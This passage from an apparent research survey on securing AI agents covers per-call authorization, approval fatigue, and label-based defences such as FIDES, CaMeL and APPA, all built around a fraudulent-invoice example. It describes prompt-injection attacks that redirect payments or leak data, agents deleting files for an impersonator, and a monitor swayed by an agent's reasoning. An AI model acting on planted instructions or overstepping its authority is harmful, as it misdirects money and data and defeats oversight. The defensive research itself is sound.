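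An ordinary payment run would involve the whole combination that this system forbids, because the accounts-payable agent reads invoices written by outsiders, sees confidential prices and makes payments. The company would have to approve exceptions or divide the work, for example by having one agent read the invoices and pass only checked amounts to another.

### When the task description is ambiguous or false

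All of these methods can go wrong if the task description is unclear. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can lead Progent to produce a policy that permits more than the task needs. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and assume that the request has one meaning. They suggest that the agent could restate the task for the user to confirm. For "pay everything due this week", the clerk could check a list of invoices and remove the one the warehouse disputes. Ordinary software should probably produce that list from the invoice database, since an agent that has already read a malicious invoice might describe the payments misleadingly.

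An attacker may also influence the description. The Progent experiments assume that attackers can control anything the agent reads except the user's request. But a clerk might paste a supplier's email into the request and ask the agent to deal with it. Zhu and colleagues allow for this in MiniScope by treating the user's instructions as trusted and any text pasted in with them as untrusted. MiniScope still relies on the user to reject excessive permissions, though. Noyan warns that the classifier will "faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". None of the 600 tasks had a poisoned description, so the results don't show how often an attacker would succeed. CapScope predicts the permission ceiling early, so files the agent reads later can't affect it, but text in the request can.

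The other three limits in the ceiling still apply if the template is wrong. Suppose a pasted email gets the model to write a template that permits payments to any account and changes to suppliers' bank details. The owner's policy still restricts payments to the account on file. But in the payment-run table, only the template prevented the agent from editing bank details, so the agent could again change the account on file before paying, unless the owner's policy requires a second person to approve such changes in every task.

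## Checking each action before it runs

A rule such as "pay only the account on file" protects the company only if software checks every payment against it before the money leaves. Agent frameworks, the ready-made code many developers use to build their harnesses, often omit this check. They let the developer choose which tools to show the model, and then run the calls the model writes.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) uses the term "capability gating" for choosing which tools an agent can see, which is unrelated to Hardy's sense of capabilities. Per-call authorization is a separate decision about whether a specific call, with its actual values, may run for this user. Many frameworks also check the format of the values, so they would reject an amount that isn't a number, but they would not catch a fraudster's account number this way because it has the same format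 as supplier S's.

Similarly, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says a service may list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit, but it also requires the service to apply access controls. It leaves the design of those controls to whoever writes the service. In the specification's example, a shop creates a basket and returns the label `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model includes in later calls. The specification calls such a label "a name, not a capability", so the shop should check on every call whether the caller may use that basket.

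### Three frameworks without the check

Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three frameworks, looking for a default check on the values in a call. None had one.

- **LangChain and LangGraph** look up the tool by name, usually check the format of the input, and run the tool. Developers can add a step that asks a person for approval.
- **LlamaIndex** checks that the tool exists and runs it. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, the framework tells the model so and raises no security alarm.
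- **Stripe Agent Toolkit**, from the payments company Stripe, lets developers limit the available actions and the scope of the API key. Within those limits, it passes on whatever amount, customer or payment reference the model supplies.

The audit didn't cover Stripe's own servers, which may run more checks. Mellafe Zuvic treats the gap as a design choice that leaves the check to developers, not as a software vulnerability.

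To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic connected LangChain to a simulated merchant and gave it a fixed call that redirected the merchant's income to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain made the change. Mellafe Zuvic then put ScopeGate, a program that checks each call, in front of the tool, and it refused the same call because the account wasn't on the merchant's verified list.

Models do write such calls. In a companion test of 27 models, attackers disguised their instructions as a necessary part of the task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini. Newer models may do better, but a company that processes thousands of invoices has a reason to choose a cheap model.

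### Invoice 1042 in five stages

ScopeGate is ordinary software and doesn't use a language model. The company writes its policy, and Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of it may come from a model's output. That rule would exclude the model-written templates in systems such as Progent. The table shows the five stages applied to the payment run, with a hypothetical limit of 2,000 euros.

| Stage | Question | Correct payment of invoice 1042 | A call it refuses |
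|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the policy list this tool? | `pay_invoice` is listed | Any call to an unlisted tool that edits bank details |
| Authorization | Is each restricted value on its approved list? | Supplier S's recorded account is on the list | Payment to the account number in the email |
| Money ceiling | Is the amount a real number from 0 to 2,000? | 1,840 is within the range | Payment of 18,400 euros |
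| Protection against repeats | Did trusted software attach a key for this payment? | The harness attached one | A payment without a key |
| Default refusal | Did the call pass every stage without an error? | Yes, so it runs | A call that makes the check crash |

The money stage has to check that the amount is inside the range. An earlier prototype checked only whether the amount was above the ceiling, so it let through NaN ("not a number"), a special value that computers use for undefined results. Every comparison with NaN is false, so the check never found NaN to be above the ceiling.

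Some wrong payments still pass all five stages. ScopeGate checks each value separately, so it would let the agent pay invoice 1042 into another approved supplier's account, or pay 1,990 euros instead of 1,840. To prevent this, the payment service has to compare the account and amount with those on the invoice.

ScopeGate's protection against repeats is also weak, because it checks only that a key is present. If the harness creates a new key for every call, a second payment of invoice 1042 will also pass this check. The harness should derive the key from the invoice number, and the payment service should reject a key it has already received. That would also stop the agent from splitting the bill into two payments of 920 euros, although it would block legitimate instalments too. Companies can't rely on MCP for this. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security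 Agency, warns that the protocol doesn't directly enforce protection against repeated operations.

To test ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic wrote 48 unauthorized calls that used tricks such as look-alike letters and misspelled tool names, and ScopeGate refused them all. A language model then had 40 turns to get past it and saw the reason for each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorized attempts failed. The test closest to the invoice 1042 case used a simulated payment assistant and a fraudulent message that resembled a routine finance update. Two cheap models each tried to pay the fraudster in all ten of their trials, and ScopeGate refused every payment.

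These results are believable because software can easily compare a value with a list. They don't show how much legitimate work ScopeGate would block. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main test, but a check that wrongly refused 10% of legitimate calls would still have about a 35% chance of allowing all ten.

### The session identifies the user

The policy may allow the clerk to make payments but forbid a sales representative from doing so, so the check must use the requester's identity. That identity can't come from the conversation, because anyone can claim there to be the clerk.

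*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) recounts a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study by Shapira and colleagues. Someone changed their Discord display name to match an agent owner's, then opened a private channel with the agent. The agent inferred from the name and tone that this was its owner, so it deleted its memory and settings files and reassigned administrative access. In another case, an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset, but the person who confirmed it was the outsider who had requested it.

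In Stack Overflow's sample fix for the Instagram takeovers, ordinary software takes the requester's identity from the authenticated session. The model never supplies this value, so no message can change it. For the accounts-payable agent, the harness would attach the sales representative's login to any request the representative makes, and the payment service would refuse to pay. The NSA points out that MCP makes tying a session to an identity optional, so the developer has to build this link.

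### Old flaws behind a new interface

A service that knows who the user is must still check what that user may do. In *The Agent in the Middle*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 44 documented vulnerabilities in web applications, including online shops and WordPress plugins. They built agent interfaces based on each application's legitimate uses, without looking at the vulnerabilities, and had a trusted component supply the user's identity. They then attacked each application in three ways: directly, through a script that called the new interface, and through an agent that used it. The attacker was the agent's own user.

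With one tool per workflow, 40 of the 44 flaws remained exploitable, including 14 of the 15 in which a validly formed request breaks a rule about ownership, roles or the order of steps. The agents provided little protection. Claude Code and Codex carried out all 40 attacks that the interface allowed, and Grok Build carried out 38, failing on the other two because of malformed or abandoned calls. One attack let a customer get a refund without returning the goods. The attacker asked Claude Code only to submit the return, and the agent added two earlier steps that the attack needed.

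The design of the interface made much more difference than the choice of agent.

| Interface | Flaws still exploitable | Legitimate workflows available |
|---|---|---|
| One tool per backend operation | 42 of 44 (95%) | 46 of 50 (92%) |
| One tool per workflow | 40 of 44 (91%) | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| One tool that takes a plain-language query | 17 of 44 (39%) | 23 of 50 (46%) |

The query interface looks much safer, but it also removed more than half the legitimate workflows, and an agent that can do less has fewer ways to cause harm. To control for this, Yang and colleagues compared the interfaces on the 21 workflows that all three supported, which involved 17 of the flaws. Nine of those flaws were exploitable through the query interface, compared with 16 and 15 through the other two. In most of the attacks that failed, the query interface had turned the query into a few fields with fixed types,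 and the harmful value didn't get through. So restricting values can reduce risk without removing a function, although the sample is small.

Yang and colleagues built the interfaces themselves and don't offer the 91% as an estimate for real services. They recommend that the backend check every request, however it arrives.

### Running exactly what the check approved

Suppose the check approves "pay invoice 1042 to the account on file", and the payment service looks up that account a minute later. If someone changes the record in between, the money goes to the new account, even though the request is the same. The request should therefore contain the account number itself, and the harness should run the copy that passed the check.

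Under European payment rules, a code that confirms an online payment is valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw. Kodathala and colleagues extend this restriction to every part of an agent's call. Their gateway stores the call in a standard form and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the call changes. The user's phone signs the hash, and the gateway runs only the stored call, once, before the approval expires.

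They also examined ten systems that run agents. Of the eight where they could measure how closely approvals matched calls, four left a way to change the call after approval. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar gate for automatic checks. The gate verifies that the selected values, the effect and the permission belong to exactly the same action. It then uses up the permission so that two simultaneous calls can't both use it.

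### What the approver needs to see

A person can approve exactly the action that runs and still misunderstand it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so the request gives the user no reason to object.

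They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse agents' actions, half of which were harmful. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact values in the call | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The values, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
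| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% |

For the auditor's file, the last screen stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from stating the consequence might be due to chance, since only 20 people saw each screen. The median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the short description.

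In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new, clearer screen design helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

Who writes the description also matters. Kodathala and colleagues tested an agent that was supposed to email a report to the user's boss but secretly copied an outsider. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. When the agent described its own action and left out the extra recipient, all 15 approved. When trusted software generated the description from the call itself, all 15 refused. The team didn't test people, but people couldn't have found the outsider in the agent's description either.

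### Approval fatigue

Even a well-designed approval prompt doesn't help if people stop reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

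The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so 13.6% may be too pessimistic. The company also had an interest in the result because it was promoting an automatic alternative. But the decline within sessions is consistent with fatigue, and other evidence points the same way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

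A long record of approvals is poor evidence of what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that approvals may reflect tiredness or deadlines, which matters for systems that learn permissions from past decisions. The effect of a refusal can also be unclear. After one practitioner refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

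Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent permission prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely inspect or control. Claude Code's auto mode, one such reviewer, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw in Anthropic's experiment.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer, itself a language model, sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action, as Mythos 5's reasoning did with a different monitor. In an earlier evaluation, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer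 had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

### Draft first, pay later

A company can ask for fewer approvals by having the agent prepare a batch of actions before it runs any of them. The accounts-payable agent drafts all of Friday's payments, and the clerk approves one list instead of answering 40 prompts. People may also review one list more carefully than a series of prompts. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of individual requests, although some who rejected a plan presumably just preferred a different one.

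SC Media's *After the identity fix*, a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, recommends splitting high-impact operations, such as payments and password resets, into a draft step and a separate commit step. The commit tool checks the session's state and that the draft is recent, and it can also require a person's approval. Kale argues that hidden instructions might trigger a draft but the commit step would detect the mismatch. That seems too optimistic if no person has to approve the commit, because a fraudulent draft can also be recent and come from a valid session.

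The extra step is most useful when an action is hard to undo and the commit step uses information that the agent didn't supply. For a change of bank details, for example, the clerk could phone supplier S on a number the company already had. The step adds nothing if the agent can commit its own drafts. It also doesn't suit quick, reversible actions such as looking up an invoice, where it would only bring back the constant prompts.

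### Payments that nobody wanted

Suppose supplier S sends a second copy of invoice 1042 under the number 1061, and the invoice database lists it as due. The payment goes to the right account, the amount is below the ceiling, and the new invoice number produces a new key. The clerk is logged in and has permission to pay. The payment passes every check even though the company doesn't owe the money.

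If invoice 1061 were for a genuine second order at the same price, the agent would send the same call. A check that reads only the call, the session and the policy would therefore have to allow both payments or refuse both, even though the clerk wants only one of them.

SC Media proposes that the tool also check the user's intention. When the user makes a request, software outside the model signs a record of the request and the type of operation it calls for. The tool refuses any call that doesn't match the record. This would stop an agent asked to summarise a document from changing a customer's email address, but not the payment of invoice 1061, because the clerk did ask the agent to pay invoices.

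More facts can settle some of these cases. The payment service could require a delivery record for each invoice, which would expose the duplicate. But the clerk may have agreed with supplier S by phone to delay a payment that is otherwise due. If nobody recorded that agreement, the agent would have to ask the clerk.

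## Narrowing permissions as a task proceeds

Whether an email or a payment is safe can depend on what the agent has already read. At the start of Friday's run, the accounts-payable agent can safely reply to any supplier. Once it has opened supplier S's price list, a reply to a rival could leak the prices. Once it has opened a stranger's email, instructions in that email may prompt its next payment.

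*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, points out that access limits control whether an agent can obtain information, but not what the agent does with it afterwards. In all eleven real attacks the paper analyses, information went somewhere it should not have.

One response is to take permissions away during the task. Let P₀ be the capability ceiling, and let Pₙ be what the agent may still do after step n. The rule is

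Pₙ₊₁ ⊆ Pₙ

so each step leaves the agent with the same permissions or fewer. Hidden text can't win back a lost permission, because nothing that happens during the task can restore one. But the order of the work now matters. An agent that answers the rival first and then opens the price list can finish both jobs, while one that opens the price list first can't send the answer.

### Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet

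Silverlock's Agent Access Model (2026) applies this rule. It is a reference architecture from Cloudflare, which sells such controls, and it includes no test results. It is designed mainly to stop agents from sending out confidential data. Whenever a protected event occurs, its Trust Ratchet component removes permissions from the whole task, including work the agent has delegated.

The company decides in advance which events narrow an agent's permissions and which permissions each event removes. Reading a protected record might block the agent's access to all outside destinations, and a certain kind of database query might reduce the data the agent can search. A task can also start with restrictions if nobody has classified its prompt, its restored memory or the data it received from another task.

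In Silverlock's example, a finance agent fetches a settlement report from a payment processor every night, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team's channel. It can also open a support case with the processor. The report counts as protected, so the ratchet removes the agent's access to the processor and to support cases before the model sees the report. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to follow it, but the harness blocks the attempt. The network would also block a direct connection to the same destination.

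The harness holds the report back until every enforcement point has confirmed the new restrictions. Otherwise the model might have the report while a network gateway still applied the old rules, and an agent can copy out a whole table during that gap. Another part of the task may also have a connection open. So each enforcement point has to stop using the old rules, clear any stored decisions and acknowledge the change. The harness cancels or finishes calls in progress, and the network closes or rechecks open connections. A faulty gateway that doesn't acknowledge the change could stop the night's work, even when nobody is attacking.

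Once a running task loses a permission, nobody can restore it, not even the person in charge of the task. Work that needs the permission has to start as a new task. Protected data keeps its restrictions when it moves into the new task, unless an authorized step lowers its classification. If the restrictions didn't carry over, an agent could get around its lost permissions by passing its notes to the new task.

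Silverlock doesn't guarantee that every permitted output is safe. Data can still leak through an approved destination that an attacker has taken over, an output format that is too permissive, or a route that the harness and network don't control. The finance agent's summary is therefore limited to a status and totals, with no free text.

The design also assumes that each task acts on one party's authority. Suppose an agent serves both Alice, who may see revenue figures, and Bob, who may not. If it answers Bob using a document that only Alice may read, it leaks the figures. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that fully solves this, and suggests labelling each item in the agent's context with the authority used to obtain it.

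### Labels for secrecy and trust

The ratchet restricts a whole task at once. If the company revoked the agent's permission to pay whenever it read an outside email, one message from a stranger would stop all of Friday's payments. Information-flow control is more selective because it labels individual pieces of data and restricts where each may go and what it may influence.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts. The secrecy part lists who may read the data. The trust part records whether the data came from a trusted source. When software combines x and y into a new value z, the labels combine as follows:

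- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
- z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted

The budgets in ChainCaps, which shrink as an agent combines data, follow the first of these rules. Two checks then use the labels. Before data leaves, every recipient must be on the data's list of readers. Before a consequential action such as a payment, the decision to act and the important values in the call must come from trusted data.

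The table applies this to the email announcing new bank details for supplier S.

| Item | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's instruction | Finance, the bank | Yes |
| The account on file | Finance, the bank, supplier S | Yes |
| The account number in the email | Anyone | No |
| A payment to the account on file | Finance, the bank | Yes |
| A payment to the account in the email | Finance, the bank | No |

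Both payments pass the secrecy check because the bank is allowed to read them. The second fails the trust check because its account number came from an outside email. Unlike an access token, the label records where the number came from. The trust check would also block a genuine change of bank details sent the same way.

Labels can also catch the trick of updating the account on file before paying it. In Costa and colleagues' formal model, whatever a tool call writes gets a label at least as restrictive as the call's own, so a supplier record based on the email would also be untrusted. This works only if the supplier database stores the labels, which ordinary databases don't.

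The hardest part is tracking data through the language model. ChainCaps assumes that everything a model has read influences what it writes. With trust labels, this assumption would block even the payment to the account on file once the model had read the email.

### FIDES: hiding text from the model

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built FIDES to avoid this problem by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's sight. For the payment run it would work like this:

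1. The clerk's instruction is trusted, so the model starts in a trusted context. It asks for supplier S's recent emails.
2. The harness checks the label on each part of the result. It stores the untrusted parts in variables and shows the model only their names, such as `email_1.body`.
3. The model can pass a variable to another tool without reading it. It can also put a question about the variable to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable with the same untrusted label.
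4. If the main model needs the text to decide what to do next, it can open the variable. Everything it writes from then on is untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels on the context and on the values in the call.

The agent can therefore send the clerk a summary of the emails without the main model reading them. The clerk's address comes from a trusted source, and the policy can allow untrusted text in the body of the message. Hidden text in the emails could still make the quarantined model write a misleading summary, but it couldn't change the recipient.

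Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark the Progent team also used. They paired each of its 97 ordinary tasks with every attacker goal in the same setting. They labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The table shows the share of tasks GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
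| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Excluding cases that the benchmark misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its checks turned off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. So the checks provide the security, and hiding text lets the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise block. The travel tasks were the exception, because many of their tools were allowed to run in an untrusted context anyway and GPT-4o struggled to use the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of them.

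FIDES causes many of the banking failures by design. These tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example by scheduling a payment, and FIDES blocks payments once the agent has read the file. Much of an accounts-payable agent's work is like this, so the banking column is probably the best guide to what it would lose under FIDES.

One task succeeded for the wrong reason. The user had asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction's description was in a hidden variable, which the agent never opened. The agent judged the transaction suspicious only because the amount was large, and changed the password. The checks allowed the change because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

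### Counting approvals

Comparing an agent that has these defences with one that has no checks may exaggerate how much the defences reduce its usefulness. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that companies usually make an agent without checks ask for permission before doing anything consequential. A fairer test is to measure how much work each agent can finish without asking.

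Prudentia is a version of FIDES that tells the model about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. Before opening a variable, the model has to explain why it needs the contents and which calls will follow. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential call. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks.

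These figures exclude errors unrelated to attacks. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that a label check can replace a person looking for prompt injection, but not one looking for the model's own mistakes. For example, a duplicate of invoice 1042 in the company's own database would carry a trusted label, so the check would not catch it.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan first

Google DeepMind and others introduced CaMeL in 2025. Where FIDES lets the model choose each step as it goes, CaMeL writes the whole plan before anything untrusted arrives. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the process:

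1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The privileged model never sees the results.
3. When the program has to extract something from free text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model without tools, which returns a value such as a date or an account number.
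4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and passes the tags on to anything computed from it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python examines the values and their tags and allows or refuses the call.

If the program looks up each due invoice and pays the account on file, an email can't add a second payment, because the program has no such step. But fixing the steps doesn't protect the values used in them. Suppose the clerk asked the agent to apply any new bank details that suppliers had sent. The program would correctly extract the account number from the email and pay that account, unless a policy blocked the payment. One example rule from Nikolaou and colleagues bars a payment if either the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source.

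A written plan also allows checks beyond the safety properties that Schneider's monitors can enforce. CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, examines every path through the planned program before it runs, so it can check that a required event will eventually happen, such as the closing of any ticket the agent opens. If the plan fails the check, the model gets the path that failed and tries again. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the number of paths finite, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

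### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL can't respond to information that its program doesn't provide for. If an invoice mentions a short delivery, an ordinary agent can look up the warehouse record, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already includes that step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that this limitation caused most of CaMeL's failures on harmless tasks.

In tests with teams of agents on 112 tasks about maintaining industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Better models seem to write better plans, though two models are not much evidence for a trend.

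Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on values, however, so their version would not refuse an account number taken from an email. With such policies, CaMeL may complete fewer tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks CaMeL completed. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run of CaMeL's released code on the whole benchmark, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The paper's own rival system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 but let a few attacks through.

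Separate models also use more tokens, the units of a few characters that providers charge for. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and found that the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did without a defence. FIDES can use many more tokens on long tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the tokens of an unprotected agent, and the FIDES version added 29.6 times. The FIDES version sent the planning model the full history at every step, while the CaMeL version planned once.

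### Where the tracking loses the label

Labels protect only the part of a system that tracks them. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave three agents CaMeL's protection and asked them to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. One agent read the applicant database, another coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

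The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary, including the planted text, into its instruction to the third agent. The third agent treated everything the coordinator sent as a trusted request, so its privileged model read the text and added an email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. An accounts-payable agent that forwards a supplier's note to a separate payment agent would be open to the same attack.

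Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data and its labels, which the receiving agent's privileged model never sees. The team tested this on a version of AgentDojo that splits each task among several agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each model.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
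|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point with the two strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from the last row that newer models don't need such protection, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and attackers who could adapt beat every leading model in a large competition.

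Garby and colleagues found a subtler gap inside CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a program handles a secret bank balance in these steps:

1. Set `flag` and `rich` to true. Both are public.
2. If the balance is above 10,000 euros, set `flag` to false.
3. If `flag` is true, set `rich` to false.
4. If `rich` is true, email an outsider.

With a high balance, step 2 changes `flag` and labels it secret. The program then skips step 3, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label, and the interpreter allows the email. With a low balance, step 3 makes `rich` false and no email goes out. The outsider learns whether the balance is above 10,000 euros, even though the program never sends a secret value. CaMeL retries failed programs, which worsens the leak because each failure can reveal one more fact.

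An attacker would probably struggle to exploit this gap, because the privileged model writes the program without seeing outside text. It matters more to anyone who relies on CaMeL as a guarantee. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language that closes the gap, and proved its rules correct with a proof checker. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

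FIDES deliberately leaves a similar gap. It tracks where secret data goes, but not what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues judged that blocking such inferences would rule out too many tasks.

### APPA: continuing after a restriction

Labels that only become stricter eventually leave an agent unable to finish. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that if a call fails because the agent has read something untrusted or secret, no further reading can fix it. An ordinary agent doesn't know this and may keep retrying. APPA instead works out which approved steps would let the call go ahead, and offers them to the agent:

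- complete a missing earlier step, such as getting a manager's sign-off;
- ask a person or an approved program to allow this exact call once, without changing any labels;
- run the data through an approved cleaning program, for example one that removes personal details;
- read the risky material in a separate branch.

A branch is a temporary copy of the agent. It starts with its parent's restrictions, since otherwise the agent could escape them by copying itself. It reads the material and returns an answer in a form the parent fixed beforehand, such as yes or no, a number within a range or a choice from a list. APPA then discards everything else the branch read or wrote, but it can't undo an email or payment the branch has already sent.

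For supplier S, a branch could read the email and report only whether it asks for a change of bank details. If so, the agent asks the clerk to phone the supplier. Hidden text could make the branch give the wrong answer, which would cause a needless call or delay a genuine change, but it couldn't redirect the money. The form of the answer has to be chosen carefully, because a form with room for an account number would also accept the fraudster's number. Kravchenko and colleagues stress that checking the form of an answer doesn't make the answer true.

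APPA also takes into account what a call will read before allowing it. One tool in the tests collects a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. APPA adds the ledger's label before deciding whether to allow the call. A monitor that checked only what the agent had already read would allow the call and detect the ledger only after it had been emailed.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three 2026 models on 20 simulated corporate workflows that they had designed. APPA completed 87–91% of the tasks, and none of 600 attacks succeeded. Two configurations based on FIDES completed 36–46% of the tasks and let through 26–35% of attacks. These results are weak evidence about FIDES itself, because the policies in those configurations left out several rules that the workflows depended on, such as a rule about the exact recipient. On an independent benchmark, APPA again stopped every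 attack but completed fewer tasks than one FIDES configuration when both used a DeepSeek model.

With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of the corporate tasks. This fell to 56.5% without branches and to 35% without the suggested ways forward. No attacks succeeded against either reduced version, so these features helped the agent complete more tasks without making it less safe.

### Deciding what to trust and what to release

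Any system of this kind needs a way to relax a label. It can endorse data, which means treating it as trusted even though it came from an untrusted source, or declassify it, which means letting more people read it.

Prudentia lets the user endorse a document before the agent opens it. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, the user endorses an email containing a ten-item to-do list, and the agent can then carry out all ten items without requesting approval for each. But the endorsement also covers any hidden instruction in the email that the user didn't notice. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar option for declassification because whether a secret may be released depends on who will receive it and why, so the user decides on each call instead.

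Automatic exceptions are harder to review. FIDES can let a company's policy accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text, on the grounds that one bit can't carry an attacker's instructions, but that answer could still determine whether an agent pays a bill. Costa and colleagues didn't use this option in their tests. Garby and colleagues object that nobody looking at a particular run could tell an intended exception from a leak. Programs in their language must state each endorsement explicitly, so an auditor can find them all.

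An accounts-payable agent would need endorsements constantly, because the amount on an invoice also comes from the supplier. Under strict labels, the agent couldn't pay invoice 1042 until someone endorsed the 1,840 euro amount. Companies already compare each invoice with the order and the delivery record. Software could use this check to endorse the amount when all three agree, and send the remaining invoices to the clerk.

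The clerk has no such records to check new bank details against, so he or she has to confirm them by phone. If the clerk skips the call and copies the account number from a forged email into the supplier's record, the fraudster's account becomes trusted data, and every later payment to it passes the check.

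## Whether agents choose the less powerful tool

A capability ceiling can still leave an agent with two ways to do the same job. Suppose the accounts-payable agent can correct the due date on invoice 1042 through a form that changes one invoice and logs the change, or through a database tool that can overwrite any record. It may have the database tool because another part of the task needs it, or because the service offers nothing narrower. Both calls pass the permission check, but a mistake with the database tool could damage far more than one invoice.

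### Six tools that can all do the job

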